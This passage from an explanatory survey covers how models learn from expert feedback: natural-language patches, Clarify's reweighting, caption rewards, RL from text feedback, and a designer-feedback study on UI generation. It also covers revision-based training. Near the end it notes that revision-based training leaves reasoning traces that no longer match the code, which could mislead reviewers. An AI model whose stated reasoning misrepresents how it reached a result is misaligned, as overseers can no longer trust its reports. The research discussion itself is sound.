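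The second model received the graph and a comment on which events overlapped, then generated a new graph. Repeated events fell from 2.11 to 1.25 per graph. Madaan and colleagues then gave the graphs to a classifier that answered the questions. On one collection of questions, its accuracy was 78.3% without a graph, 78.8% with the original graph and 79.5% with the corrected one. The paper's main reported gain of at least 1.2 points is therefore relative to using no graph. Correcting the graph raised accuracy by 0.7 points on this collection.

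The judges in this experiment found it hard to compare so many events, so the researchers used a program that detected overlapping words and generated all the comments by rule. An expert's comments would be much less predictable.

### Patches that apply under a condition

A comment that stays in the instructions can influence unrelated requests. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this by writing corrections as conditional sentences, which they call patches. One of their patches, "If food is described as bomb, then food is good", should change a model's prediction for "The tacos were the bomb" but not for "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

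One part of the network, the gate, estimates the probability g that the condition holds for a given text. Another part, the interpreter, makes a new prediction from the text and the consequence. If f is the original prediction and I is the interpreter's, the final prediction is

g × I + (1 − g) × f

Suppose the original model gives the sentence about tacos a 0.30 probability of being positive, the gate gives 0.9 and the interpreter gives 0.95. The final probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. If the original probability for the sentence about the authorities is 0.10, the gate gives 0.02 and the interpreter again gives 0.95, the final probability is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.117, so the patch barely changes the prediction. If the developer has written several patches, the software applies only the one with the highest gate value, g.

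Murty and colleagues first trained the network to use patches, using artificial reviews made from templates. A network could do well on such reviews while ignoring the patch, because it could learn from the labels alone that "greasy" is a negative word. The researchers therefore replaced such adjectives with invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the network could learn their meaning only from the patch. After this training, developers could add, edit or delete patches without training the network again.

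In sentiment tests on constructed sentences, the patched model gave the intended answer every time a patch applied and never changed a prediction when the patch didn't apply. The researchers also tried inserting the patch before the text, with no gate. For patches that dictated the answer, this method gave the intended answer in 68.7% of cases and changed 36.2% of the predictions it should have left alone.

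The result was milder on real restaurant reviews. When a reviewer liked the food but not the service, or the reverse, the patched model followed the patch in 79.6% of cases, compared with 55.7% for plain insertion. Both methods left more than 97% of the other predictions unchanged. T5, the underlying model, follows instructions much less well than current models do, so plain insertion would probably do better with a current model.

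Murty and colleagues looked at 10 to 20 errors before writing patches for the groups of reviews where the model did badly. They report that it could take as many as 100 labelled examples to match the effect of one to seven patches.

### From a phrase to new weights on the training data

A classifier that takes only images can't use a patch or an instruction, so a comment can change it only through training. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) is an interface that automates this. It shows images from one class at a time, with correctly classified images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

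The gull on the lake would appear on the left, among the correct images. To discover the shortcut, the ornithologist has to notice that many of the misclassified waterbirds on the right are among trees, and she then writes "trees". If the collection contained no waterbirds on land, the classifier would make no such errors, and she would see no sign in the interface that the lake affected its predictions.

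The software then uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, e₁ and e₂, which point in similar directions when the phrase fits the image. Their similarity is

sim = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between them. Every image whose similarity to "trees" is above a threshold counts as an image with trees. The interface displays the two resulting groups, so the user can see how the software has interpreted her phrase.

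It also displays an error score, which measures how well the phrase separates wrong predictions from right ones. For each possible threshold, the software calculates the share of wrongly classified images above it and the share of correctly classified images below it, then averages the two. If A is the highest average, the error score is 2 × (A − 0.5).

Suppose the classifier got five waterbirds right, with similarities to "trees" of 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.24, and five wrong, with similarities of 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.27. All five of the wrong images are above a threshold of 0.20, and four of the five right ones are below it. The average of 100% and 80% is 90%, so the error score is 0.8. The user can choose the threshold herself or accept the one with the highest score. If she has tried several phrases for a class, the software retrains with the highest-scoring phrase.

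Retraining keeps the same images and labels but changes how much each image counts. Lee and colleagues tried two rules. One gives the two groups equal total weight, and the other trains only on whichever group currently has the higher loss. The example below uses invented losses for 1,000 training images of waterbirds, of which 50 match "trees".

| | Classifier that relies on water | Classifier that relies on the bird |
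|---|---|---|
| Average loss on 950 images without trees | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average loss on 50 images with trees | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary average over all images | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| Average with equal weight for each group | 1.025 | 0.300 |
| Loss of the worse group | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Ordinary training favours the classifier that relies on water, because the 50 difficult images have only 5% of the weight in the average. If the groups have equal weight, each difficult image counts 19 times as much as each other image, and the classifier that relies on the bird has the lower loss. The rule based on the worse group also favours the classifier that relies on the bird.

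Lee and colleagues keep CLIP's image features fixed and retrain only the last layer of the classifier. A correction can therefore change a feature's weight in the classifier, but it can't add a feature that CLIP lacks.

The phrase affects the classifier only by dividing the images, so it can work for a reason its author didn't have in mind. The phrases behind the participants' best results on Waterbirds include "beak" and "artic birds", neither of which names a background.

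### What people achieved with Clarify

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online. All were native English speakers with some programming experience, and none needed to know anything about machine learning. They corrected a Waterbirds classifier and one that recognised blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, spending an average of 2.7 minutes on each classifier.

The table gives worst-group accuracy first, then average accuracy. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, needs the correct group label for every training image.

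| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% / 96.0% | 31.1% / 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with classes balanced | 48.6% / 95.2% | 65.8% / 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% / 90.7% | 88.8% / 92.9% |
| Clarify, one of the researchers | 75.7% / 83.8% | 89.1% / 92.1% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% / 88.1% | 89.2% / 91.8% |

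The paper reports that participants improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 17.1%, but doesn't state whether this means percentage points or which baseline it uses. None of the baselines in its results gives that figure as an average over the two collections. The average participant gained 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA over ordinary training, and 21.2 and 17.9 points over class-balanced training. These averages use each participant's best phrase, so a first attempt would probably achieve less.

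Labelling every image still worked better than the average participant's phrase, by 11.5 points on Waterbirds and 5.5 on CelebA, but the best participant's phrase came within about a point on both. A larger version of CLIP left less to correct on Waterbirds. Ordinary training already reached 79.5%, and a researcher's phrase raised this only to 81.8%. On CelebA, a phrase raised the larger model's worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 88.8%.

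Participants also found faults that nobody had planted. Gender was already a known shortcut on CelebA, and one participant reported that "men" was among their highest-scoring phrases. Others noticed that the classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair.

For ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes, the researchers did the annotation themselves. Software narrowed the classes to 100 and suggested ten keywords for each. The researchers then identified 31 subgroups on which a standard classifier did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors inside buildings but failed on every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 subgroups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2%.

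Lee and colleagues compared their phrases with those of Bias-to-Text, a program that finds such keywords automatically. Its top suggestion for the bighorn, a wild sheep, was "goat", which describes the animal rather than what causes the classifier's errors. The program's subgroups were easier than the researchers', with an accuracy of 45.2%, and retraining on them lowered this slightly to 44.3%. The researchers' own phrase was among the program's top ten for only five of the 31 classes, so human judgement contributed a good deal, even though software had done the preparatory work.

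### Comments turned into rewards

A comment concerns one output, but a model's outputs change as it learns. *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (Ling and Fidler, 2017) addresses this problem with a model that captions photographs. Crowd workers rated 9,000 captions and found errors in 5,150. For 4,174 of these, other workers wrote a sentence about a mistake, highlighted the faulty phrase and corrected it.

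One worker commented on a caption about a cat that there was a dog on the sidewalk, not a cat. Ling and Fidler trained a second network to apply such comments to new captions. It labels each phrase of a new caption as correct, wrong or not relevant to the comment. Given this comment, it labels "a dog" correct, "a cat" wrong and "on a sidewalk" not relevant. The phrases receive rewards of +1, −1 and 0, which the software adds to a general score for the caption's similarity to reference captions. Training then makes phrases with high rewards more likely.

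On the paper's combined measure of caption quality, a model trained with comments and corrected captions scored 106.1, compared with 104.9 for a model trained by reinforcement learning on one ordinary caption per image. A model trained on the same corrected captions without the comments scored 105.3, so the comments account for about two thirds of the small gain over reinforcement learning.

A newer way to turn language into rewards is to have a language model write a program that calculates them. Tayal and colleagues describe Eureka, in which a language model drafts such a program and revises it using summaries of how training went. The program has to run and to measure what the person meant. An expert who asks a robot to handle samples "gently" might get a program that penalises speed but doesn't account for grip.

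### Fine-tuning on the revised answer

Fine-tuning can also train a model on an output revised to follow a comment. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) presents one such method, imitation learning from language feedback. A language model generates several revisions of its output in response to a person's comment. Software selects the revision that incorporates the most feedback, and fine-tuning trains the model to produce it. The experiments were on summaries, and the paper reports that combining comments with comparisons worked better than using either alone.

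Imitating only the successful revisions ignores what the failures could teach. Work from 2026 uses both. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the fact that an expert's comments are available during training but usually not afterwards, when users want a good answer on the first try. The model answers x₀ with y₀, receives a comment, and produces a revision y₁. Training then adjusts the probability that the model would have given y₁ in response to x₀ alone, with no comment in sight. The parameters move in the direction

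A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where π(y₁ | x₀) is the probability of the revision given the original request, and ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would raise it fastest. The factor A sets the size and sign of the step. It is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

Suppose the model answers a puzzle four times and is right once, so the average reward is 0.25. If A is a revision's reward minus that average, training makes a correct revision (A = 0.75) more likely and a wrong one (A = −0.25) less likely.

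A more common method subtracts the average reward of the revisions themselves. If the comments are good enough that all four revisions are right, every A is zero and the model learns nothing. With eight revisions that each have a 95% chance of being right, this would happen about 66% of the time.

In a second method, Song and colleagues trained the model to predict the comment from the request and its own answer. A model trained this way can later generate comments on its own work and revise it without a human.

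The table compares these methods on four tests. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles, MATH500 contains competition math problems, and in the two writing tests a language model scores the writing from 1 to 10. "Rewards only" is reinforcement learning without comments.

| Method | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 | 5.71 |
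| Rewards only | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| Trained on revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Trained to predict comments | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Comments helped a lot on the logic puzzles but only a little in mathematics. A model can get better at using comments without getting better at doing the task unaided. When Song and colleagues rewarded both the first answer and the revision but did not train the model to give the revised answer on its first try, its accuracy on the puzzles without a comment was 35.2%, slightly below the result of training with rewards only.

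The comments again came from a language model, not a person. That model had 235 billion parameters and the model in training had 8 billion, so some of the gain may come from the larger model passing on its own ability. The results show what frequent, competent comments can do, but an expert could hardly write so many.

### Revising the prompt automatically

Software can also use comments to rewrite text without changing the model's parameters. Song and colleagues compared their methods with Feedback Descent, a 2025 technique that improves text step by step through pairwise comparisons. An engineer could use such a technique to develop a standing instruction. An expert could read that instruction and object to it, which they couldn't do with a change in parameters.

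On the story-writing benchmark LitBench, Feedback Descent scored 8.25, close to the fine-tuned models. It reached 41.5% on MATH500, about four points higher than the model with no further training, and 5.5% on the logic puzzles, where it made no difference. A prompt may be enough to tell a model what kind of story to write, but a small model that can't solve a puzzle seems to gain little from better wording. Song and colleagues were testing Feedback Descent as a rival to their own methods. They used only one small model, so stronger models may benefit more.

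### Vague comments

A true comment is no use to the software if it doesn't distinguish the model's errors from its correct predictions. Some of Clarify's participants wrote remarks as general as "the model is wrong", and others described the class itself. If every photograph shows a bird, the phrase "bird" matches all of them about equally, so no threshold separates the errors. Users can see this problem in the error score, and one participant described combining several criteria, such as dark backgrounds and a lot of trees, to raise the score. Participants who knew little about how the classifier behaved sometimes noticed only large, obvious objects.

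An interface can prompt people to write more specific comments. Ling and Fidler asked crowd workers to describe a caption's mistakes one at a time. In the 2,999 comments where workers asked for a replacement, they identified the incorrect word in 89% and supplied the correct word in 89%. This worked because a caption's mistakes are easy to separate. A historian who thinks an essay gives too much weight to one cause may have no single phrase to point to.

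Detail also matters when comments are used for fine-tuning. In one experiment, Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Models trained on revised answers did worse with this sentence than with full comments, on both the logic puzzles and mathematics.

### Misread comments

When a model converts words into rewards or groups of images, its mistakes become part of the correction. Ling and Fidler's network sorted 74.7% of phrases correctly at best. If it wrongly labels a phrase irrelevant, the comment is wasted, and if it marks "a dog" as wrong after a worker has asked for a dog, training pushes the captioning model away from the right word. The network couldn't detect such a conflict because it had no access to the photograph, and the rewards were the same size whether its confidence was high or low.

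Language models are much better at interpreting comments now, but they can still misjudge what an error means. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive an accurate error message from a program and attribute the error to the wrong cause. The same could happen with an expert's comment. If a pharmacist writes that a dose is too high, the model might lower the number when its real mistake was using the wrong weight for the patient.

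The best protection against a misunderstood comment is to show the expert how it was interpreted before any training. Clarify does this with its two groups of images. Rewards are much harder to inspect, because an expert can't tell from thousands of +1 and −1 values which comments the network misunderstood.

### Corrections that spread too far

Clarify's average participant raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%. Group DRO, which used the correct group for every image, also lowered average accuracy, to 88.1%. About two thirds of Clarify's loss therefore seems to come from giving a small group so much weight, and the rest may come from phrases that put the wrong images in the group. On ImageNet the overall loss was small, but the 31 phrases covered only a small part of the collection.

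A prompt can also affect tasks it wasn't meant for, and advice that suits a story may be wrong for a report. Feedback Descent improved stories on LitBench but scored 5.30 on WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing, compared with 5.71 with no further training.

Murty and colleagues found that fine-tuning on labelled examples sometimes fixed one fault by creating another. Testing only the cases the expert complained about would miss the new fault, so they also tested sentences to which a written correction did not apply and counted how many predictions changed.

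### Concepts the image-text model does not recognise

Clarify can correct a fault only if CLIP can recognise what the user names. Lee and colleagues caution that CLIP has limited coverage of medical images and scientific data, and that the method excludes faults that are hard to describe briefly or require specialist knowledge. Expert feedback would be most valuable in these areas, but the experiments with Clarify tested none of them.

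Suppose a radiologist suspects that a classifier detects a collapsed lung by looking for the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier would fail on untreated patients, so she writes "no chest drain". If CLIP can't tell whether an X-ray shows a drain, the similarity scores between her comment and the X-rays will have no useful order, and the threshold will divide the patients more or less at random. Retraining will then give extra weight to an arbitrary group.

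She could tell from a low error score that something is wrong, but not whether she has misjudged the classifier or CLIP has failed to recognise the drain. With few images, the score is unreliable even for detecting a problem, because the software picks the threshold that gives the highest score. With two correct and two incorrect predictions, a phrase with random similarities would still score 0.42 on average.

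Lee and colleagues suggest building specialist knowledge into the system. An image-text model trained on X-rays might recognise the drain, though someone would have to test that first. Otherwise the radiologist herself would have to label which images show a drain and which don't.

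## Does a comment, a sketch, an edit or a ranking teach a model most?

To compare kinds of feedback fairly, researchers need to have the same experts spend equal time on each, then train a model on each set of results. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, using a language model that writes the code for a web page from a short description, such as a login screen for a bank. They recruited 21 professional designers at a large technology company. The designers had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience, whereas the video-description experiment used students. Each designer used four feedback interfaces in random order, for 10.5 minutes each.

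In the ranking interface, a designer saw two screens for the same description and chose the better one. In the commenting interface, she saw one screen and typed a list of criticisms. In the sketching interface, she drew boxes or points on the screen, rather than a new design, and typed a remark for each. To revise a screen, she edited it in a design program.

| Interface | Completed by all 21 designers | Average time for each |
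|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 pairs | 12 seconds |
| Comments | 152 screens | 87 seconds |
| Sketches | 181 screens | 73 seconds |
| Revisions | 64 screens | 207 seconds |

Designers typed less when they could point to part of the screen. Their text averaged 42.2 characters in the sketching interface and 87.1 in the commenting interface, where they had to describe which part they meant. They also made more remarks per screen when sketching, 2.7 compared with 1.9. A designer who could draw a box might write that a piece of text should be larger, while one who couldn't was more likely to write that the screen had a poor information hierarchy, meaning that the layout doesn't lead the eye to what matters most.

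Ranking was the designers' least familiar task. They estimated that they spent 9% of their working time on anything like it, compared with 26% each on commenting and sketching, and 33% on revising.

### How each response became a preference pair

The training method needed preference pairs. A ranking already provides a pair, but for comments, sketches and edits, the software had to produce a second screen to pair with the original.

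When a designer wrote comments, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the language model that had made the screens, used the list of comments to rewrite the original screen's code. The rewritten screen then counted as preferred over the original.

Sketches went through the same model, but the software first matched each box to a part of the page. It chose the element with the highest intersection over union, which is the area the box and the element share divided by the total area they cover together. If a designer draws a 20,000-pixel box around a 12,800-pixel button, the whole button is inside the box, so its score is 12,800 / 20,000 = 0.64. The 120,000-pixel panel behind the button contains the whole box, so its score is 20,000 / 120,000 ≈ 0.17. The software attaches the remark to the code for the button because it has the higher score.

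For revisions, the designer's edited screen was the preferred one and the original was the other. No language model had to interpret anything.

The designers did not check the rewritten screens. If a designer complained that the total price was hard to find and the language model made every number on the page larger, the new screen would still enter the training data as an improvement. The quality of a pair made from a comment therefore depends as much on the model's skill as on the designer's.

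### How often a second judge agreed

Wu and colleagues measured quality by how often reviewers agreed with the designers' preferences. Six members of the research team, all specialists in human-computer interaction, chose the better-designed screen in pairs from all four interfaces. They didn't know which interface a pair came from or which screen was supposed to be better. They agreed with the designers' preferred screen in 49.2% of pairs from rankings, 57.3% from comments, 63.6% from sketches and 76.1% from revisions. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

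The researchers made 695 choices in total. Their overall agreement of 61.7% is almost exactly the plain average of the four rates, so they probably judged about 174 pairs of each kind. With that many pairs, each rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. The difference between revisions and rankings is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between sketches and comments could be.

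Few of the pairs that the professional designers ranked had an obvious winner, so their low agreement with the researchers does not show that they rank screens no better than chance. The model generated 32 screens for each description, an automatic scoring program called UIClip kept the best eight, and the ranking interface showed two of those at random. Wu and colleagues expected low agreement for this reason. The two groups also answered slightly different questions. When both screens were poor, the designers chose the better starting point for repairs, while the researchers always chose the better design.

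Feedback also depends on the designer's taste. Earlier projects, including a collection of design critiques called UICrit, gave designers written guidelines, but differences between designers still made the feedback noisy.

A before-and-after pair is easier to judge, because the second screen was made only to fix faults in the first. The agreement rate therefore depends on how easy the pairs are as well as how reliable the designers' judgements are. It also doesn't necessarily predict what a model will learn, as CH-Wang and colleagues found with highlighted passages.

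### From pairs to a trained model

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the pairs from each interface. It takes a description and a screenshot and returns a score, s. For a preferred screen with score s⁺ and another with score s⁻, the loss is

max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where m is a small margin, set to 0.01. If the preferred screen scores 0.30 and the other 0.25, the lead of 0.05 exceeds the margin, so the loss is 0 and the pair changes nothing. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, and training raises the score of the preferred screen and lowers the other. A wrong label has the same force in the wrong direction.

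The training settings limited the advantage of having many pairs. Every reward model trained for at most 100 steps with 32 pairs in each, and about half of those pairs had labels from UIClip instead of a designer. That leaves at most about 1,600 designers' pairs, counting repeats. Over 100 steps, each of the 64 revisions would appear about 25 times and each of the 1,063 rankings once or twice, so using rankings gave the reward model more varied examples but not more training.

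The generating model then wrote about 400,000 pages for some 11,600 new descriptions, and the reward model scored them. For each description, the highest-scoring page and another chosen at random became a new preference pair. Fine-tuning on these pairs made the generating model more likely to write pages like the highest-scoring ones.

The six researchers compared six models: the original, one trained with UIClip alone, and one for each kind of designer feedback. They judged screens from two models at a time, without knowing which model had made which screen.

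Training with UIClip alone improved on the original model. The model trained on sketches did best, followed by the one trained on revisions. Comments and rankings produced no improvement or a slight loss, and the model trained on rankings did worst. Neither the gap between sketches and revisions nor the losses from comments and rankings were statistically significant.

In a second experiment, the reward model based on sketches also improved two other models from the Qwen family. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, then beat GPT-5, a much larger model that newer ones have since overtaken. Wu and colleagues credit the improvement to the 181 sketched screens, but this experiment had no models trained with UIClip alone, so we don't know how much of it came from the designers. Even before receiving any designer feedback, Qwen3-Coder beat the older model trained on sketches, so moving to a newer base model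 helped more than adding the designers' feedback to the old one.

### Quantity against quality

A large amount of unreliable feedback can sometimes be worth more than a small amount of reliable feedback. Suppose each label is right with probability p. Information theory measures how much the label reveals about the correct answer, in bits, as

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

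A label carries between 0 bits of information, if it is no better than a coin toss, and 1 bit, if it is always right. If we use the agreement rate as the probability that a label is right, multiplying the bits per label by the number of pairs per designer gives a rough estimate of the information each designer provides in 10.5 minutes with each interface. Wu and colleagues did not make this calculation.

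| Feedback | Pairs per designer | Agreement | Bits per pair | Bits per designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 50.6 | 49.2% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Comments | 7.2 | 57.3% | 0.015 | 0.11 |
| Sketches | 8.6 | 63.6% | 0.054 | 0.47 |
| Revisions | 3.0 | 76.1% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Speed helps rankings so little because a label's value drops quickly as its accuracy approaches 50%. It takes about 100 labels that are right 51% of the time to match one that is right 60% of the time. A designer completed almost 17 rankings for every revision, far too few to make up the difference.

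The calculation ranks revisions above sketches, but the model trained on sketches did better than the one trained on revisions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the greater number of sketches made up for their lower agreement. The difference between the two models may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for or against the calculation.

The figure for rankings is fragile because agreeing with a second judge, who can also be wrong, isn't the same as being accurate. Suppose the designers and the researchers each independently picked the better of two similar screens 60% of the time. They would agree on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs, well within the margin of error around 49.2%. A designer's rankings would then be worth 1.47 bits, more than any other kind of feedback in the table.

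The calculation also treats all correct labels as equally useful. Raters would agree almost perfectly when comparing a page from a strong model with one from a very weak model, but Wu and colleagues point out that such trivial pairs may do little to help a model choose between outputs with subtle differences. A preference pair also carries at most one bit of information, however much work went into it. A designer who spends three minutes moving a price, enlarging a button and correcting a colour has made several decisions, but the calculation counts only the verdict that the new screen is better.

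### Sketches were also comments

Every box or point came with a typed remark, so the study compares written comments alone with written comments attached to marks. The success of the sketches is therefore not evidence that drawing teaches a model more than writing.

The sketching interface also collected more feedback in the same time. It produced about 490 remarks (2.7 per screen across 181 screens), compared with about 290 from the commenting interface. The marks may have helped by showing the language model where each remark applied, as Wu and colleagues suspect, or by encouraging designers to make more remarks and more concrete ones. A direct test would give the language model the same remarks with and without their boxes.

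Comments may have had disappointing results mainly because of Qwen2.5-Coder's limitations. Enlarging a line of text takes only a small change to the code, but improving the information hierarchy requires the model to decide what matters most on the screen, which is part of the designer's expertise. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to carry out comments better. If they do, comments could overtake sketches or revisions without designers changing how they give feedback. Broad comments might even become more valuable than narrow ones, since a fault in the hierarchy affects the whole screen, while a line of text that is too small affects only part of it.

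Revisions depend much less on the abilities of the language model, so the result for them is more likely to last.

### The same kind of judge twice

Members of the research team judged both the training pairs and the final models. They didn't know which model had made each screen, which protects against favouritism but not against a taste the researchers share. Suppose the designers preferred dense screens and the researchers preferred sparse ones. The two groups would often disagree about rankings, and a model trained on the designers' rankings would learn to make dense screens. The researchers would then rate that model worse, even though it had learned what the designers wanted.

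High agreement and a high final rating could therefore reflect how closely the feedback matched the researchers' preferences. Designers from outside the team would have been better judges of whether the models had learned to design.

The final test was also small, with 405 comparisons, or about 27 for each pair of models. One model has to win at least 20 of those 27 for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. The ratings are somewhat more reliable because each combines about 135 comparisons, but they still wouldn't reveal small differences.

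The judges saw only a screenshot of the top of the page, so a design that looks clear but is awkward to use would have done well.

Wu and colleagues give another argument for revisions that doesn't depend on these measurements. If the total price is hard to find on a checkout page, one designer might give it a stronger colour and another might move it to an empty part of the screen. These revisions don't conflict, because each shows the model an acceptable repair. If the same designers ranked two screens instead, both screens might hide the price, and the rankings wouldn't record that the designers had noticed the same fault.

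### Ranking whole groups at once

Wu and colleagues compared the richer interfaces with a very basic way of ranking. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a better one for teaching simulated robots to move. A circular chart displays all the movements a robot has tried, with similar movements in nested groups. A user clicks on a branch to select a whole group, watches the videos, removes any that don't belong, and decides which of two groups comes closer to the movement she wants. The chart also shows which comparisons she has already made.

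Each decision produces several preference pairs. Pairing a group of eight movements with a group of five gives 40 possible pairs, but robots trained on all the pairs often settled into mediocre behaviour. The software therefore samples only as many pairs as there are movements in the larger group, eight in this case, and includes every movement at least once.

The choice of comparisons matters as much as their number. When a robot starts learning to walk, most of its attempts end in a fall. If the user records only that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. The user also has to record less obvious preferences, for example that crawling forward is better than lying still.

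To help her find them, the software trains three reward models from different random starts and looks for comparisons on which they disagree. It scores two groups with the formula

score = v_between / (r × v_within + ε)

Here v_between is the models' average disagreement over pairs with one movement from each group, and v_within is their average disagreement over pairs from the same group. r is the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If v_between is 0.8 and v_within is 0.2, two groups of equal size score 4, and groups of six and three score 2. The software suggests the groups with the highest score, but the user can ignore the suggestion.

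Kompatscher and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users on six tasks, with five training runs for each method. The simulated users knew the true quality of each movement, apart from some random error. One kind of user compared single movements, another compared groups the software suggested, and a third explored the chart to choose its own groups.

| Simulated user | Preference pairs from 400 comparisons | Average reward with an equal number of pairs |
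|---|---|---|
| Compares two movements | 400 | 0.582 |
| Compares suggested groups | 1,209 | −0.003 |
| Chooses its own groups | 690 | 0.920 |

With 400 comparisons each, the robots trained by users who chose their own groups earned 69.34% more reward on a common scale than those trained with single comparisons. The robots trained on suggested groups earned 41.3% more, but that difference could be due to chance. The last column of the table shows a separate test that limited every method to the same number of preference pairs. In that test, suggested groups did significantly worse than single comparisons. Pairs from one group decision repeat much of the same information, so 1,209 of them contain less information than 1,209 separate judgements. The users who chose their own groups still had the highest average, but their lead over single comparisons fell just short of statistical significance.

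The simulation gave exploration an advantage, because the simulated explorer chose groups using their true average rewards, which spread its comparisons evenly from the worst movements to the best. A real person would have to recognise those differences by watching videos.

Some evidence also comes from people. Kompatscher and colleagues taught a one-legged robot a double backflip in 34 minutes with 1,032 preference pairs, and report that in an evaluation with experts the new interface produced 86.7% more preferences than single comparisons. According to *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a summary from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, participants found the tool more efficient and more useful but harder to use, though there were few participants.

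On the earlier calculation, an increase of 86.7% would only raise the value of the designers' rankings in the Apple study from about 0.01 bits to 0.02. Choosing better pairs could do much more, because designers will give more reliable answers when they can see a difference. Removing the most closely matched pairs would be a simple start, although some of them may be the ones that would teach the model most.

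Movements are also easier to group than designs. Software can compare the angles of a robot's joints over time, but two screens with nearly the same layout may differ in the one detail that a designer cares about. And most of the robot tests had a known right answer, such as running forward, while two good designers may want different things from a screen.

### Training on the revision itself

A revision can contain a design the model would never have produced, but the Apple study made little use of this advantage in training. It used the revised screens to train only the reward model, and the generating model then learned from the best of its own pages. If none of those pages placed the price where the designer had moved it, the generating model had no example of her solution to imitate.

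Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, trained the generating model directly on revised work. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs programs, revised 200 working websites made by two language models in response to criticism of the sites. No person edited a page, so the experiment tests a way of using revisions but not the quality of experts' revisions.

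Such a model builds a website in many steps, so the finished website isn't enough to train it. The software replayed the original steps and recorded which one had last written each line of code. When the agent changed a line, the software made the same change in the step that had last written it. For example, if step 12 had created a search box without a label and the agent later added the label, the new version of step 12 creates the box with its label. The researchers checked that the altered steps produced the revised website, then fine-tuned the model on those steps.

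The criticism came from four sources. Twenty-four people, six of them with professional experience of web design, each tried 15 tasks such as searching for a product, then watched recordings of their attempts and wrote down any problems. A language model that accepts video looked for problems in the same recordings. One agent tried to use the websites, and another only read their code. The table shows, for each trained model, how many of 184 tasks a software agent could complete on 14 new websites it made.

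| Source of criticism | Criticisms | Tasks completed, Inkling Small | Tasks completed, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Users' written comments | 341 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of the same users | 585 | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Agent that used the websites | 544 | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Agent that read the code | 2,979 | 71.7% | 83.2% |

Written comments helped one model and hurt the other, while recordings of the same people helped both. People may fail to mention a problem they worked around, or not realise that the website caused it. If someone presses a search button twice because nothing seemed to happen, the recording shows it even if she writes nothing about it. But the recordings also yielded more criticisms, and the coding agent made larger changes in response, so the difference may come from the amount of feedback as well as its kind.

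Human judges, who could use the websites before choosing, also rated the models trained on recordings highest. Those models had Elo ratings of 1023 and 1014, compared with 997 and 1007 for the original models. The margins of error overlap, and Li and colleagues say the results don't establish a definite order.

Reading the code produced by far the most criticisms, and no other source did better when the agent used the criticisms to repair existing websites. The share of completed tasks rose from 81% to 86% for one model's websites and from 94% to 97% for the other's. Yet the models trained on those repairs completed the fewest tasks on new websites and had the lowest ratings. Feedback that improves an existing page can therefore still be poor training data. For comments, sketches and revisions, Wu and colleagues' agreement rates measure whether the revised screen looks better than the original,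 so they don't show how well the feedback trains a model.

The method also leaves the model's reasoning trace unchanged. If the model wrote that it would sort products by name because this was simplest, and the revised code sorts them by price, the training example contains the original reason followed by code that doesn't match it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce inconsistencies, but they kept the original reasoning because the agent's own reasoning could refer to parts of the website that didn't yet exist at that step. A model trained this way may learn to write better code without learning the reason for it, and its reasoning trace could mislead a reviewer about how it reached the result.

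## When does describing a rule work better than labelling examples?

An expert who corrects one screen or website at a time may see the same fault repeatedly. A one-sentence rule can cover thousands of cases, but only if she can put what she knows into words. Some of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't state it. An ornithologist, for example, may recognise a distant gull from the way it flies without being able to say what she noticed. She can still pass this knowledge on by labelling photographs, provided that the model can find the pattern in her labels.

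### One filter built in three ways

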